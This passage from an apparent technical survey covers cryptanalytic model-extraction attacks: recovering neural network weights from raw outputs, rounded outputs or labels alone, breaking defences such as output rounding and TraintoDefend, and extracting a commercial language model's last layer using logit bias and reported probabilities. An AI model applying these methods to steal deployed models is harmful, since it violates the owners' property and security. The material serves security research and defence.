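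The table shows how many neurons the attack recovered in networks with four hidden layers. A neuron counts as recovered if the attack found its signature. The first three networks were trained on artificial data and the last on CIFAR-10.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | ReLU, all layers | Leaky ReLU, all layers | ReLU, last hidden layer | Leaky ReLU, last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 20 of 32 | 25 of 32 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
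| 16, 16, 16, 8 | 29 of 56 | 35 of 56 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 139 of 256 | 226 of 256 | 0 of 64 | 54 of 64 |
| 256, 256, 256, 64 | 499 of 832 | 807 of 832 | 0 of 64 | 58 of 64 |

The results for ReLU and Leaky ReLU are not directly comparable because the program used different tests to accept a neuron. For ReLU, it accepted a neuron only if the equations had a single clear solution. For Leaky ReLU, it accepted any candidate close enough to the victim's true weights, which a real attacker could not check. Under these tests, Leaky ReLU looks much easier to copy, especially in the last hidden layer of the larger networks.

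The strict test may also explain some of the zeros for ReLU. If a neuron in the third layer never switches on, one weight of every neuron in the fourth layer remains undetermined, and the test rejects those neurons. Biswas and colleagues found one third-layer neuron that was inactive on every input they tried in the network with 56 hidden neurons, and two in the network with 256. They consider this consistent with the explanation but not proof of it.

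With both activation functions, the program read the victim's gradients and hidden activations and used the true weights of earlier layers. The intended attacker would see only labels, so this was not an end-to-end attack.

The finished copy of the Leaky ReLU network agreed with its CIFAR-10 victim on only 58.3% of images, even though 807 of 832 neurons had been recovered. A distilled copy agreed on 52.9%. One likely reason for the low agreement is that only about 54% of the signs were correct, which is hardly better than guessing.

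### Remaining limits on depth

The method caused the barrier after the third hidden layer. Foerster et al. and Liu et al. attacked the same architecture with the same help, and the attack that had stalled in the fourth layer then recovered most of every layer. The exponential search for signs was also avoidable. Rounding errors are harder to avoid, and Liu et al. consider them the main limitation of their end-to-end attack. Better calculations have reduced these errors before and may do so again, but the victim network's outputs have only 64-bit precision.

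In wide networks, computing time is the more immediate limit. The attack compares critical points in pairs, and 100,000 points form about 5 billion pairs. Liu and colleagues reduce this number by discarding many of the deeper critical points, which they can identify without further queries because the weights computed from them tend to vary more. In the network with sixteen hidden layers, this raised the share of useful points from 12% to as much as 27%. They estimate that discarding these points would make the comparison at least five times as fast, but their hardware could not handle a full test.

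Attacks on somewhat wider networks continue to improve. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports end-to-end copies of image classifiers with 16 neurons per layer and four or six hidden layers, made by an attacker who saw only labels. The attack recovered every neuron except those that never or almost never switch on, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of random inputs.

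Better methods will probably not make every deep network easy to copy, since the six-hidden-layer networks that Chen, Gollakota and colleagues built around a cryptographic key should resist them too. Liu and colleagues describe their attack as running in polynomial time, but this refers only to the computation its steps require, and the attack is not guaranteed to find enough critical points in a given network.

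## Attacks when the attacker sees less: labels only, rounded outputs, low-precision arithmetic

Most of the analytic attacks described so far read the victim's raw outputs as 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. Real services often return less, such as rounded scores or only a label, and many networks compute with 32-bit or 16-bit numbers. These limits all make the attacks harder, but researchers have found ways around each of them on at least some networks.

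### Why small steps need many digits

As a reminder, the attack on one hidden layer measures the change in slope at a critical point x* as

D(v) = [f(x* + c·v) − 2·f(x*) + f(x* − c·v)] / c

In the three-input network attacked by hand earlier, D is 3 along the first axis at (1, 0, 0). With c = 0.000001, the outputs are

f(1.000001, 0, 0) = −2.499999

f(1, 0, 0) = −2.5

f(0.999999, 0, 0) = −2.499998

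The numerator is 0.000003, and dividing by c gives 3. If the service rounds its outputs to five decimals, all three become −2.50000, so the numerator is zero and the calculation no longer reveals the neuron.

The larger step of 0.1 used earlier restores it, because the outputs there have only one decimal and rounding doesn't change them. In general, if the service rounds to multiples of s, each output is off by at most s/2, so D is off by at most 2s/c. This bound is 20 for the tiny step and 0.0002 for the larger one.

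But the step cannot grow indefinitely. With c = 2, the left-hand point is (−1, 0, 0), which lies beyond the second neuron's boundary, and D is 2.5. An attacker who sees rounded outputs therefore needs linear regions that are wide compared with the rounding increment.

### Rounding as a defence

Rounding a model's outputs is an old defense against copying. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) found that rounding confidence scores to three or four decimals severely weakened its attacks on several kinds of model, though it had no effect on regression trees. Training a copy to imitate the model's outputs is less sensitive to rounding, because the copy learns from many whole answers and does not depend on tiny differences between two of them. In *ES Attack* (2020), rounding to two decimals did not reduce the copies' best accuracy on average. Even when the victim returned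 only zeros and ones, most copies were more than 80% accurate.

The main test of output rounding against analytic extraction is *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a 2026 MIT student project by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja. They kept the network's calculations in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded only its outputs, to multiples of 2^(1−N). They then ran the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues on three small networks with three seeds each. The attack succeeded in eight of nine cases at N = 64 and in none at N = 32, where the rounding step is only about 5·10⁻¹⁰.

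The project then adapted the attack by making the steps as large as possible. The attacker starts with a small step and quadruples it until the outputs at its two ends are at least 64 rounding increments apart, which limits the error in the slope to about 1.5%. If a query at the midpoint shows that the output is not linear across the step, the attacker halves it. The attacker then compares the slopes in neighbouring regions to find the weights, much as in the attack on gradients by Milli and colleagues.

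The table shows how often each attack succeeded. The adapted attack was tested on two networks, one with a single hidden layer of 10 neurons and the other with a single hidden layer of 20, using three seeds for each.

| N | Rounding step | Average relative change in outputs | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5·10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 20 | 2·10⁻⁶ | not reported | not reported | 6 of 6 |
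| 18 | 8·10⁻⁶ | not reported | not reported | 5 of 6 |
| 16 | 3·10⁻⁵ | 5·10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

The standard for success here is loose: the copy's average error had to be below 50% of the average output. The best copies at N = 32 had an error of about 0.01%, and at N = 20 the error was still below 10%.

More queries do not help once the rounding is too coarse. On a network with 40 hidden neurons, the attack ended with an error of 11% after 9 million queries at N = 20, and 68% after 31.5 million queries at N = 16. A move long enough to change the output by many rounding increments usually crossed another neuron's boundary.

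Noman and colleagues conclude that a defender needs N = 16 or less, and that N = 8 is safe, but one of their own results casts doubt on this. In a single run on a network with two hidden layers of 15 neurons, the error was between 11% and 12% at N = 32, 16 and 8. If other seeds give similar results, the safe setting depends on the network, and an owner could not find it in a table like this one.

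Honest users lose little accuracy either way. At N = 32, the change is about a million times larger than 64-bit rounding noise, not smaller as the project states, but few users would notice an error in the tenth digit. If the service draws fresh random noise for every query, an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers, so the noise increases the number of queries needed but doesn't prevent the attack.

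Rounding the weights protects a network much less than rounding the outputs. It slightly changes the function the network computes, but that function is still piecewise linear, with creases as sharp as before. The original attack worked almost perfectly on networks with 16-bit weights and failed only at 8 bits.

### Networks that calculate in 32 or 16 bits

Low-precision arithmetic rounds the victim's input as well as every later calculation. Near 1, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart, so an input of 1.0001 is rounded to 1, which erases the attacker's change before it reaches the first layer. Rounding inside the network also leaves small irregularities in the output that can look like creases.

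These errors then grow as the attacker subtracts, divides and solves equations. Xu, Zhang and Wang analysed this growth in a 2026 paper on finite precision. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) cite that analysis and point out that more precise arithmetic on the attacker's side cannot restore digits that the victim never returned.

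One remedy is to use more of what each query returns. The 2020 attack reads a single output, but a digit classifier has ten. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, use all of them. Suppose a first-layer neuron has incoming weights (1, −2, 2) and feeds three outputs with outgoing weights 3, −1 and 0.5. When the neuron switches on, the gradients of the three outputs change by

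(3, −6, 6)

(−1, 2, −2)

(0.5, −1, 1)

Every row is a multiple of (1, −2, 2). Such a table is called a rank-one matrix because it is the product of one column, here (3, −1, 0.5), and one row. Rounding errors change each entry slightly, so the measured rows are no longer exact multiples of one another. The attacker therefore uses a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, to find the column c and row r whose product is closest to the measured table S, meaning that they minimise the sum of the squared entries of S − c·rᵀ. Outputs that react strongly to the neuron influence the result more, and the extra measurements require no extra queries.

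Abad and colleagues tested this on networks with one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons. They applied each method to the same estimated critical point to recover one neuron's weights and bias, up to sign. The table shows the median of the largest error for networks trained on MNIST, after scaling each neuron's weights to length 1. The last column shows the share of crossings between two regions that the methods could use.

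| Arithmetic | One output | All outputs, fixed step | All outputs, longest step | Usable crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.1·10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0·10⁻¹⁰ | 3.1·10⁻¹⁵ | 99% |
| 32-bit | 0.0041 | 0.0008 | 0.049 | 97% |
| 16-bit | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 1.1% |

In 32-bit arithmetic, combining the outputs reduced the error by a factor of five with about a quarter of the queries. Longer steps had made the attack work on rounded outputs, but here they made it worse. The attacker has to check that a long step stays within one linear region, and at this precision the check could not distinguish a region boundary from rounding noise. In 32-bit arithmetic, 44% of accepted steps crossed a boundary on trained networks and 55% on networks with random weights, compared with none of 14,400 in 64-bit arithmetic.

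In 16-bit arithmetic, all six methods failed to recover the weights of the trained networks. The best one found directions about 48 degrees from the neuron's true weights. On networks with random weights, the best method was off by about 7 degrees, so results on random networks can overstate an attack's strength.

An error of 0.0008 in the first layer may be harmless in a network with one hidden layer but not in a deeper one. Carlini and colleagues saw errors grow about a hundredfold from the first layer to the second. At that rate, 0.0008 would become 0.08, which is larger than a typical weight in these networks after scaling.

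*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that attacks of this kind do not apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks it studies. That is fair for methods that rely on tiny differences, but it does not rule out other methods. Zheng and colleagues attacked a single Transformer block, the repeated unit of a language model, with up to about a million parameters. They first estimated each component from the block's outputs, then adjusted all the parameters together until the copy reproduced the block's answers to many ordinary-sized queries. On new inputs, the relative error of the copy's outputs was at most 0.0011 in 16-bit arithmetic and 0.0082 in BF16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits. Neighbouring numbers near 1 are 0.001 and 0.008 apart in these formats, so the copies were about as accurate as the original block's arithmetic allowed. However, the blocks had synthetic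 weights, and the attacker could submit arbitrary vectors instead of words.

### Reading a neuron from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure slopes, but can still find precisely where the label changes. The label switches at some point between an input labelled "cat" and one labelled "dog", and a binary search with 50 queries locates that point to within about 10⁻¹⁵ on an interval of length 1. The attacker gets this precision by choosing the inputs, so the outputs don't need to provide it. Earlier authors had named label-only access as a defence because it hides the slopes.

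The points where the label changes form the decision boundary. Within one linear region it is flat, and it bends where it crosses a neuron's boundary. Take a network with two inputs that answers "cat" when

x₂ − max(0, x₁ − 1)

is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The decision boundary runs along the line x₂ = 0 up to x₁ = 1, then climbs along x₂ = x₁ − 1. It bends at (1, 0), which is a critical point of the neuron.

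One bend does not determine the neuron's boundary, because many lines pass through (1, 0). Suppose the attacker finds another bend of the same neuron at (1, 5), on the border with a third class. The line through both points is x₁ = 1, which gives the weights (1, 0) and the bias −1, up to a common factor. With d inputs, each bend is a flat piece with d − 2 dimensions, and two such pieces usually determine the neuron's whole boundary. The attacker then proceeds layer by layer, as with raw outputs.

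Yi Chen and colleagues published the first attack of this kind in 2024. The number of queries grew polynomially with the size of the network, but the computing time grew exponentially because the attacker still had to search for the neuron signs. The attack worked only on two-class classifiers, and the largest network they attacked had four hidden neurons.

In 2025 Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues described a polynomial-time attack. To find the target neuron's sign, the attacker starts at a bend in the decision boundary and walks along the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer switches. This tends to happen sooner on the side where the target neuron is active, because its output changes there and affects the later layers. The difference is small, so the attacker combines results from 100 to 1,000 bends.

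Their experiments on trained networks used more information than the labels. According to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, their program computed the direction of the decision boundary from the true weights and read from inside the network when neurons switched. A later version of their paper includes a complete attack from labels, but on a network that the researchers built by hand rather than trained on data.

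### Is it really polynomial?

The polynomial-time claim assumes that the attacker can find enough bends for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo dispute this assumption. They found neurons in trained networks that are almost always active and so produce hardly any bends. Neurons that are almost always off have the same problem.

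The attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, because it never affects the output, but needs the weights of one that is always on, because it passes a weighted sum of its inputs to the next layer. Without those weights, the attacker miscalculates what the next layer receives, and a single such neuron can stop the attack.

Waiting for the neuron to switch off may take too long. If the value it receives on random inputs follows a bell curve with an average six standard deviations above zero, it switches off on about one input in a billion. At eight standard deviations, it does so on less than one in a quadrillion. The attacker also cannot easily adjust an input until the neuron switches off, because the direction to move in depends on the weights they are trying to find. Ito and colleagues report that for some neurons the number of queries needed grows exponentially with depth.

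It is less clear how common these neurons are. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had looked for always-active neurons in their network and found none. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues had called them rare. Liu and colleagues had seen neurons that were almost always active, but did not think an attacker needed to identify them individually.

Ito and colleagues also propose a way around the problem, called cross-layer extraction. Suppose an always-active neuron computes 2r₁ + r₂ + 5 from the outputs r₁ and r₂ of the layer before, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies this by 3. The later neuron receives 6r₁ + 3r₂ + 15 from it. Because the later neuron switches on and off, the attacker can recover the coefficients 6 and 3 from its bends and build a copy that passes r₁ and r₂ to it directly. The copy gives the right output as long as the skipped neuron stays on.

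This largely settles the dispute, though not entirely in favour of either side. An attacker who wants functional equivalence on every input may need exponentially many queries to find out what happens when the neuron switches off. The box network had already shown that no attack can avoid this in the worst case, even with raw outputs. But an attacker who accepts a copy that is wrong on one input in a billion does not need to find out what happens when the neuron switches off.

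### Faster grouping and more reliable signs

The attacker still has to sort the bends by neuron, and the published method did this by comparing them in pairs with a slow calculation. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues estimated that sorting a million bends this way would take weeks, and they left that time out of their results.

In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) compute an approximate weight vector from each bend. In wide layers, vectors from the same neuron point in nearly the same or opposite directions, so a dot product is enough to match them. Sorting 2,000 bends by neuron took about a minute instead of an estimated 847 hours.

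Their main test used only labels, on an MNIST network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons. They recovered the signatures of all neurons in the first two layers and of 26 neurons in the third. The first layer took about 20 million queries, the second 1.8 billion and the third 4.9 billion. An attacker would still have to find the signs. On a network with 3,072 inputs and 256 neurons in each of its first three layers, they recovered the first layer and 238 neurons of the second, but they used the victim's gradients to locate the bends.

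Finding the signs is a second problem for the polynomial-time claim. *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons, walking along the decision boundary gave the right sign at only 52% to 57% of bends. Combining this method with a system of equations still left 43 of the 512 signs wrong. Some of the wrong signs had high confidence, so correcting them by trial and error might require testing 2^52 combinations.

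Their own method determines, without walking, on which side of a bend the neuron is active. In the cat-and-dog example, the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary is (0, 1) to the left of the bend and (−1, 1) to the right. The two differ by a multiple of the neuron's weights, (1, 0), because the neuron contributes only on the side where it is active. On that side, the perpendicular therefore tends to be longer and more closely aligned with the weights, in the same or the opposite direction. The cosine of its angle with (1, 0) is 0 on the left and −0.71 on the right, so the neuron is active on the right. In a real network, many other neurons affect both directions, so the attacker needs votes from many bends.

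On an MNIST network with 320 hidden neurons, about 69% of the new method's votes were right, compared with 61% for the older method. Combined with the equations, the new method found all 320 signs in this network and all 512 in the CIFAR-10 network. In both tests, Tang and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew every earlier layer and the signatures of the current one. For the CIFAR-10 network, they also computed the perpendiculars from the true weights and only estimated how many queries an attacker would need.

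### A complete attack from labels

Ito, Miura and Todo combined all the steps in September 2026 in the end-to-end label-only attack mentioned in the previous section. Their attack also finds signs by comparing cosines, but it reuses the bends already collected for the signatures, so finding the signs usually takes no further queries. In a separate test on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, 50 bends per neuron were enough to find 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers.

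Using only labels also causes an error that raw outputs do not. Several bends can lie on the same flat piece of the decision boundary, and the attack may mistake that piece for the boundary of a neuron. To reject these false neurons, the attack looks for missing bends, much as Liu and colleagues look for missing creases. It uses cross-layer extraction to fill in missing weights.

The copies agreed with their victims on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs, but these inputs were drawn at random from a normal distribution and look nothing like digits or clothes. High agreement is also easier to achieve if the victim gives most random inputs the same few labels.

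Still, an attacker who sees only labels can now recover about as many layers as one who sees raw outputs. The end-to-end attack by Liu and colleagues, which used raw outputs, failed in the seventh layer of a network of the same width.

### Training neurons to resemble one another

Carlini and colleagues argued in 2020 that it would be surprising if neural networks resisted such attacks. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand an attacker who chooses the inputs, whereas people design networks to be accurate. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, presented the first defence aimed specifically at analytic extraction, called TraintoDefend. It adds a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the weights of selected pairs of neurons:

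loss = task loss + λ · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖², summed over the selected pairs

Similar neurons should switch at nearly the same inputs, so the attacker would measure a mixture of their weights. Protecting the first layer may be enough, because the attacks need it to reach the others. Existing attacks failed to copy the protected networks within 48 hours.

*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, published by Wu, Liu and colleagues in November 2026, found that the attacks had instead failed because the program sorted usable measurements badly. It treated two measurements as the same neuron if enough of their weights agreed, even when the rest clearly differed, and so merged neurons that the defence had made similar. The measurements were usable because neurons with similar weights can switch separately. If their biases differ, for example, their boundaries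 are nearly parallel but some distance apart, and a small step crosses only one of them.

Wu and colleagues replaced this rule with one that compares all the measured weights and the bias together. On six protected MNIST networks, the share of first-layer signatures recovered rose from 0% to 100%, with a relative error of at most 2·10⁻⁷. The attacker received raw outputs at full precision.

The defence may still make signs harder to recover. Foerster and colleagues had found that signs are hardest to recover for neurons whose weights resemble those of others in the same layer, and TraintoDefend produces such neurons. The test of the new rule covered signatures in the protected layer. Both this defence and output rounding looked effective until someone adapted the attack to them.

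### What small test networks do not establish

An attack that copies a network with 16 neurons per layer may not work on one with thousands. Wider networks have more bends to sort and more signs to find. In deeper networks, errors can grow through more layers, and neurons that rarely switch may be more common. The tests also assume that the attacker can send any real numbers, billions of times if necessary, to a network that calculates with high precision. A real service might accept only ordinary images, limit queries and run in 16-bit arithmetic, and none of these studies tests all three restrictions together.

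The largest network copied from labels alone had four hidden neurons in 2024 and 96 in 2026, so the present limits are not a reason to consider larger networks safe.

The table lists the largest networks that attackers have recovered end to end in the studies discussed so far. In every row, the attacker knows the architecture and can choose any real-valued inputs, except that inputs to the Transformer block must stay within a size limit.

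| Access | Victim's arithmetic | Largest network recovered end to end | Further assumptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs | 64-bit | One hidden layer of 512 neurons, or eight hidden layers of 8 neurons | Training repaired the wide copy; the deep copy lacks some weights |
| Outputs rounded to steps of 2·10⁻⁶ | 64-bit | One hidden layer of 40 neurons | Known rounding step; average error of 11% |
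| Raw outputs | 32-bit | No fully connected network; Abad and colleagues recovered single neurons | Critical points given; signs not recovered |
| Output vector for the last token | 32-bit or 16-bit | One Transformer block with about a million parameters (Zheng and colleagues) | Synthetic weights |
| Label only | High precision | Six hidden layers of 16 neurons | Agreement measured on random inputs |

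## Other architectures and deployed systems

Most of the analytic attacks above rely on assumptions that few commercial models meet. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why the attacks on ReLU networks do not carry over to large language models. The table compares the usual assumptions with what commercial services run and return.

| Usual assumption in attacks on ReLU networks | Commercial language models |
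|---|---|
| The attacker can send any real numbers | The model accepts only tokens |
| Every activation is a ReLU | Other activations are common |
| The layers form a plain chain | The model also has attention, normalisation and residual connections |
| A layer has at most a few hundred neurons | Widths run to thousands (8,192 in LLaMA 65B) |
| The attacker sees raw 64-bit outputs | The service returns text and at most a few rounded scores |
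| The attacker knows the architecture | The provider usually keeps it secret |

Since 2024 researchers have relaxed several of these assumptions, though usually one or two at a time.

### Convolutional networks of unknown design

A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position using the same weights. Each position therefore acts as a neuron whose weights are zero outside one patch of the image. A pooling step often follows the ReLU and replaces each small window of results with its average or maximum.

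Max pooling adds creases of its own, because the slope also changes where two results in a window tie for the maximum. Take a row of six pixels and the kernel (2, −1, 3). An attacker who measures the changes in slope finds, up to a common factor,

(0, 2, −1, 3, 0, 0) where the ReLU at the second position switches

(2, −3, 4, −3, 0, 0) where the first and second positions tie

The second vector is the difference between two shifted copies of the kernel.

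Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, read the architecture from such patterns. The block of three nonzero numbers in the first vector gives the kernel size. The smallest distance between the starts of two blocks gives the stride, or how far the kernel moves at each step. Blocks cut short at the edge of the image show that the network pads its input with zeros. Ties occur only with max pooling, and the largest shift between two tied copies gives the size of the pooling window. Average pooling instead leaves runs of equal numbers in the vectors from the next layer.

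A tie vector starts with 2 and ends with −3, up to a common factor, however far apart the two copies are. The attacker can use this pattern to group the ties from one kernel and so count the kernels.

The attacker needs to know only how many inputs and outputs the network has, and can work from raw outputs or from labels. The attack still assumes that the attacker can submit any real-valued input and that the network uses 64-bit arithmetic and ReLU. It identified the architecture of every network tested, and the weights were as accurate as in earlier attacks on known architectures. For one network, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer, copying from raw outputs took about 1.5 million queries and less than three minutes. About 214,000 of those queries were enough to identify the architecture.

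Liu, Ma and colleagues also built a network whose three convolutional layers differ in kernel size, stride, padding and pooling, and recovered every setting. The network is very small, with at most three kernels per layer, and classified only 89.3% of MNIST test digits correctly. The method assumes a plain chain of convolution, ReLU and pooling, so it does not cover image classifiers with residual connections, such as ResNet.

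### Activations without a corner

Many language models use GELU or SiLU, which curve smoothly where ReLU has a corner. SiLU is the function

SiLU(s) = s / (1 + e^(−s))

Far from zero, SiLU is almost the same as ReLU. For example, SiLU(10) is 9.9995 and SiLU(−10) is −0.0005. An attacker can therefore measure the slope in the nearly straight regions on either side of the bend. The two slopes differ by a multiple of the neuron's incoming weights, as they do at a ReLU crease.

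The bend contains the same information. Suppose that at some input to a one-hidden-layer network, only one neuron is in its curved region. The other neurons contribute straight pieces, whose second derivatives are zero. If the curved neuron has weights (1, −2, 2), the second derivatives of the output form a multiple of this table:

(1, −2, 2)

(−2, 4, −4)

(2, −4, 4)

Every row is a multiple of the weights, and even the relative signs are right.

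*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) uses higher derivatives and neighbouring linear zones to attack networks with GELU, SiLU, SELU and sigmoid activations. It reports that signatures are easier to recover for several of these activations than for ReLU. An attacker can also work out which activation function a network uses, so keeping it secret offers little protection.

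A neuron's sign can still be ambiguous because SiLU(s) = s + SiLU(−s), so reversing the neuron changes its contribution only by a linear term, as with ReLU. GELU has the same symmetry. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, credit Asselineau and colleagues with the general analysis of this symmetry.

Estimating second derivatives also requires more precise outputs than estimating slopes, because the attacker divides by the square of the step. With a step of 0.001, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ becomes a harmless 10⁻¹⁰, but an error of about 10⁻⁷, as in 32-bit arithmetic, becomes 0.1.

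PReLU is Leaky ReLU with the slope for negative inputs learned in training. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, copied such networks end to end, including some trained on MNIST. One version of their attack needs only the few highest probabilities instead of the raw outputs.

### Transformers

A transformer, the usual design for language models, is a stack of blocks that process each token as a vector. Each block has an attention part, made up of several heads, followed by a feed-forward network. For the current token, each head computes a score for every token, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the token vectors, multiplied by a matrix. The block also rescales the vectors before each part (normalisation) and adds each part's input to its output (a residual connection).

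Softmax has no creases, but an attacker can learn about the scores by repeating tokens. Suppose a head gives token A a score of s and token B a score of 0, and the attacker sends n copies of A and one of B. Together, the copies of A receive the weight

n·e^s / (n·e^s + 1)

If this weight is 0.6 for n = 3, then e^s is 0.5. With several heads, the attacker sees only the sum of their outputs. But each head's formula has a pole, a value of n at which its denominator is zero, and heads with different scores have different poles. The poles are at negative values of n, which the attacker can't query, but the attacker can fit a formula to the results of ordinary queries and calculate its poles.

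Zheng and colleagues describe two 2026 attacks that separate heads this way, and consider this method numerically fragile. One attack used 180-digit arithmetic. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) study recovering a single head from chosen queries, but describe their setting as somewhat simplified and without immediate implications.

Many feed-forward networks in language models use SwiGLU, in which each neuron applies the SiLU function to one weighted sum, the gate, and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. Shi and Fu attack such networks by comparing the outputs at opposite inputs. Suppose the gate is 2 and the other sum is 3. The neuron's value is 5.28, and at the opposite input, where the sums are −2 and −3, it is 0.72. The two values add up to 6, which is 2·3. Their difference is about 4.6, and it would be the same if the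 gate's weights had the opposite sign. The attacker can therefore use the differences to find the weights, except for the sign of the gate's weights, and then use the totals to find that sign. The attack requires direct access to the feed-forward network.

Zheng and colleagues removed that requirement in their attack on a complete block. If a sequence contains a single token, every head must give it a weight of 1, so attention only multiplies the token by a fixed matrix. Once the attacker knows this matrix, they can calculate what the feed-forward network receives and returns. They then use longer sequences to separate the heads.

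For a ReLU feed-forward network, the attack trains a network twice as wide on ordinary-sized inputs, merges neurons that switch at the same boundary, and keeps the most important ones. It does not search for creases with tiny steps, which rounding would hide. The training method resembles *Expand-and-Cluster*, so the most complete attack on a transformer block combines direct computation with training.

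The largest block had eight heads, 1,024 feed-forward neurons and 1,049,088 parameters. On new inputs, the copies' relative error was at most 2.2·10⁻¹⁵ in 64-bit arithmetic and 5.5·10⁻⁷ in 32-bit. At this size the attack needed only 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter, but each query returned 256 numbers.

A language model's users could not run this attack. It assumes a known architecture and no positional encoding (the information a model adds about token order), and it sends arbitrary vectors instead of tokens. LLaMA 65B also has about 62,000 times as many parameters as the largest block. According to Zheng and colleagues, a November 2026 attack by Lin and colleagues handles several layers and a known positional encoding. But it covers small synthetic models, runs them in 128-bit arithmetic, and receives the final internal vector of every token.

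### The last layer of a commercial language model

The clearest result on deployed models starts from the last layer. In a language model, this layer multiplies a hidden vector of h numbers by a matrix W to give one raw output for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens.

Take a model with h = 2 and four tokens, where W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might give these hidden vectors and raw outputs:

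- (3, 1) gives (3, 1, 4, 5)
- (1, 2) gives (1, 2, 3, 0)
- (2, −1) gives (2, −1, 1, 5)

The third set of outputs is the first minus the second. Every answer is a combination of two others, however many prompts the attacker tries, so the hidden width must be 2. In general, the attacker collects answers to more than h prompts and counts how many are independent.

Rounding makes this count inexact, so Carlini, Paleka and colleagues apply the singular value decomposition and look for a sudden drop in the singular values. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the drop came after the 2,047th value. On five of six open models, the estimated width was exact or off by one. On GPT-2 Small, the attack found 757 dimensions instead of 768, but an analysis of the model showed that it uses only 757.

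The attacker can also recover the last layer from the same answers, though not uniquely. In the example, (3, 1, 4, 5) and (1, 2, 3, 0) are linear combinations of the two columns of W, but the attacker cannot tell which ones, because replacing W with W·G and the hidden vector h with G⁻¹·h leaves every output unchanged for any invertible matrix G. For LLaMA 7B, W contains 131 million numbers, about 2% of the model, and this ambiguity leaves 17 million of them undetermined.

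Carlini, Paleka and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned all the raw outputs. But some services returned the logarithms of the five highest probabilities and let users add a number, called a logit bias, to the raw outputs of chosen tokens. Developers use the logit bias to make a model more or less likely to produce certain words.

Together, the two options expose every raw output. Suppose the most likely token has a raw output of 10 and the attacker wants to find the raw output of another token, which is 2. Adding a bias of 20 raises the second token to 22, putting it among the top five. The two tokens' reported logarithms then differ by 12. Subtracting the bias gives −8, the true difference between 2 and 10. (The paper's formula has the wrong sign in front of the bias.) Each query can compare four tokens with the most likely one.

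With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models in early 2024. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

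According to the paper's text, the attack on the whole layer worked for all five models, but according to its notes, the researchers did not run it on the last three, to protect the weights. For ada and babbage, the typical error per weight was at most 0.0007 with the best choice of G. On the open models, random weights were off by about 0.02.

### How the providers responded

According to the post that accompanied *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers discovered the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its service after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited queries that combine a logit bias with reported probabilities. Anthropic's models were never vulnerable because its service did not offer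 a logit bias.

These limits make the attack need more queries but do not prevent it. An attacker with only a logit bias can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, which shows how far the token's raw output was below the highest one. Locating a decision boundary from labels alone works the same way. The best version of this attack recovered raw outputs to 18 bits of precision with 3.7 queries each. When the service also reports probabilities, the attack reaches 23 bits with a quarter of a query each. Removing the logit bias, or replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, would prevent the attack.

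Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer, because it works only for a linear map and the rest of the model is not linear. The stolen layer is of little use by itself, and they saw no immediate practical consequences. The transformer attacks of 2026 recover earlier layers, but only in synthetic models and with far more access than a customer has.

### Measuring the hardware

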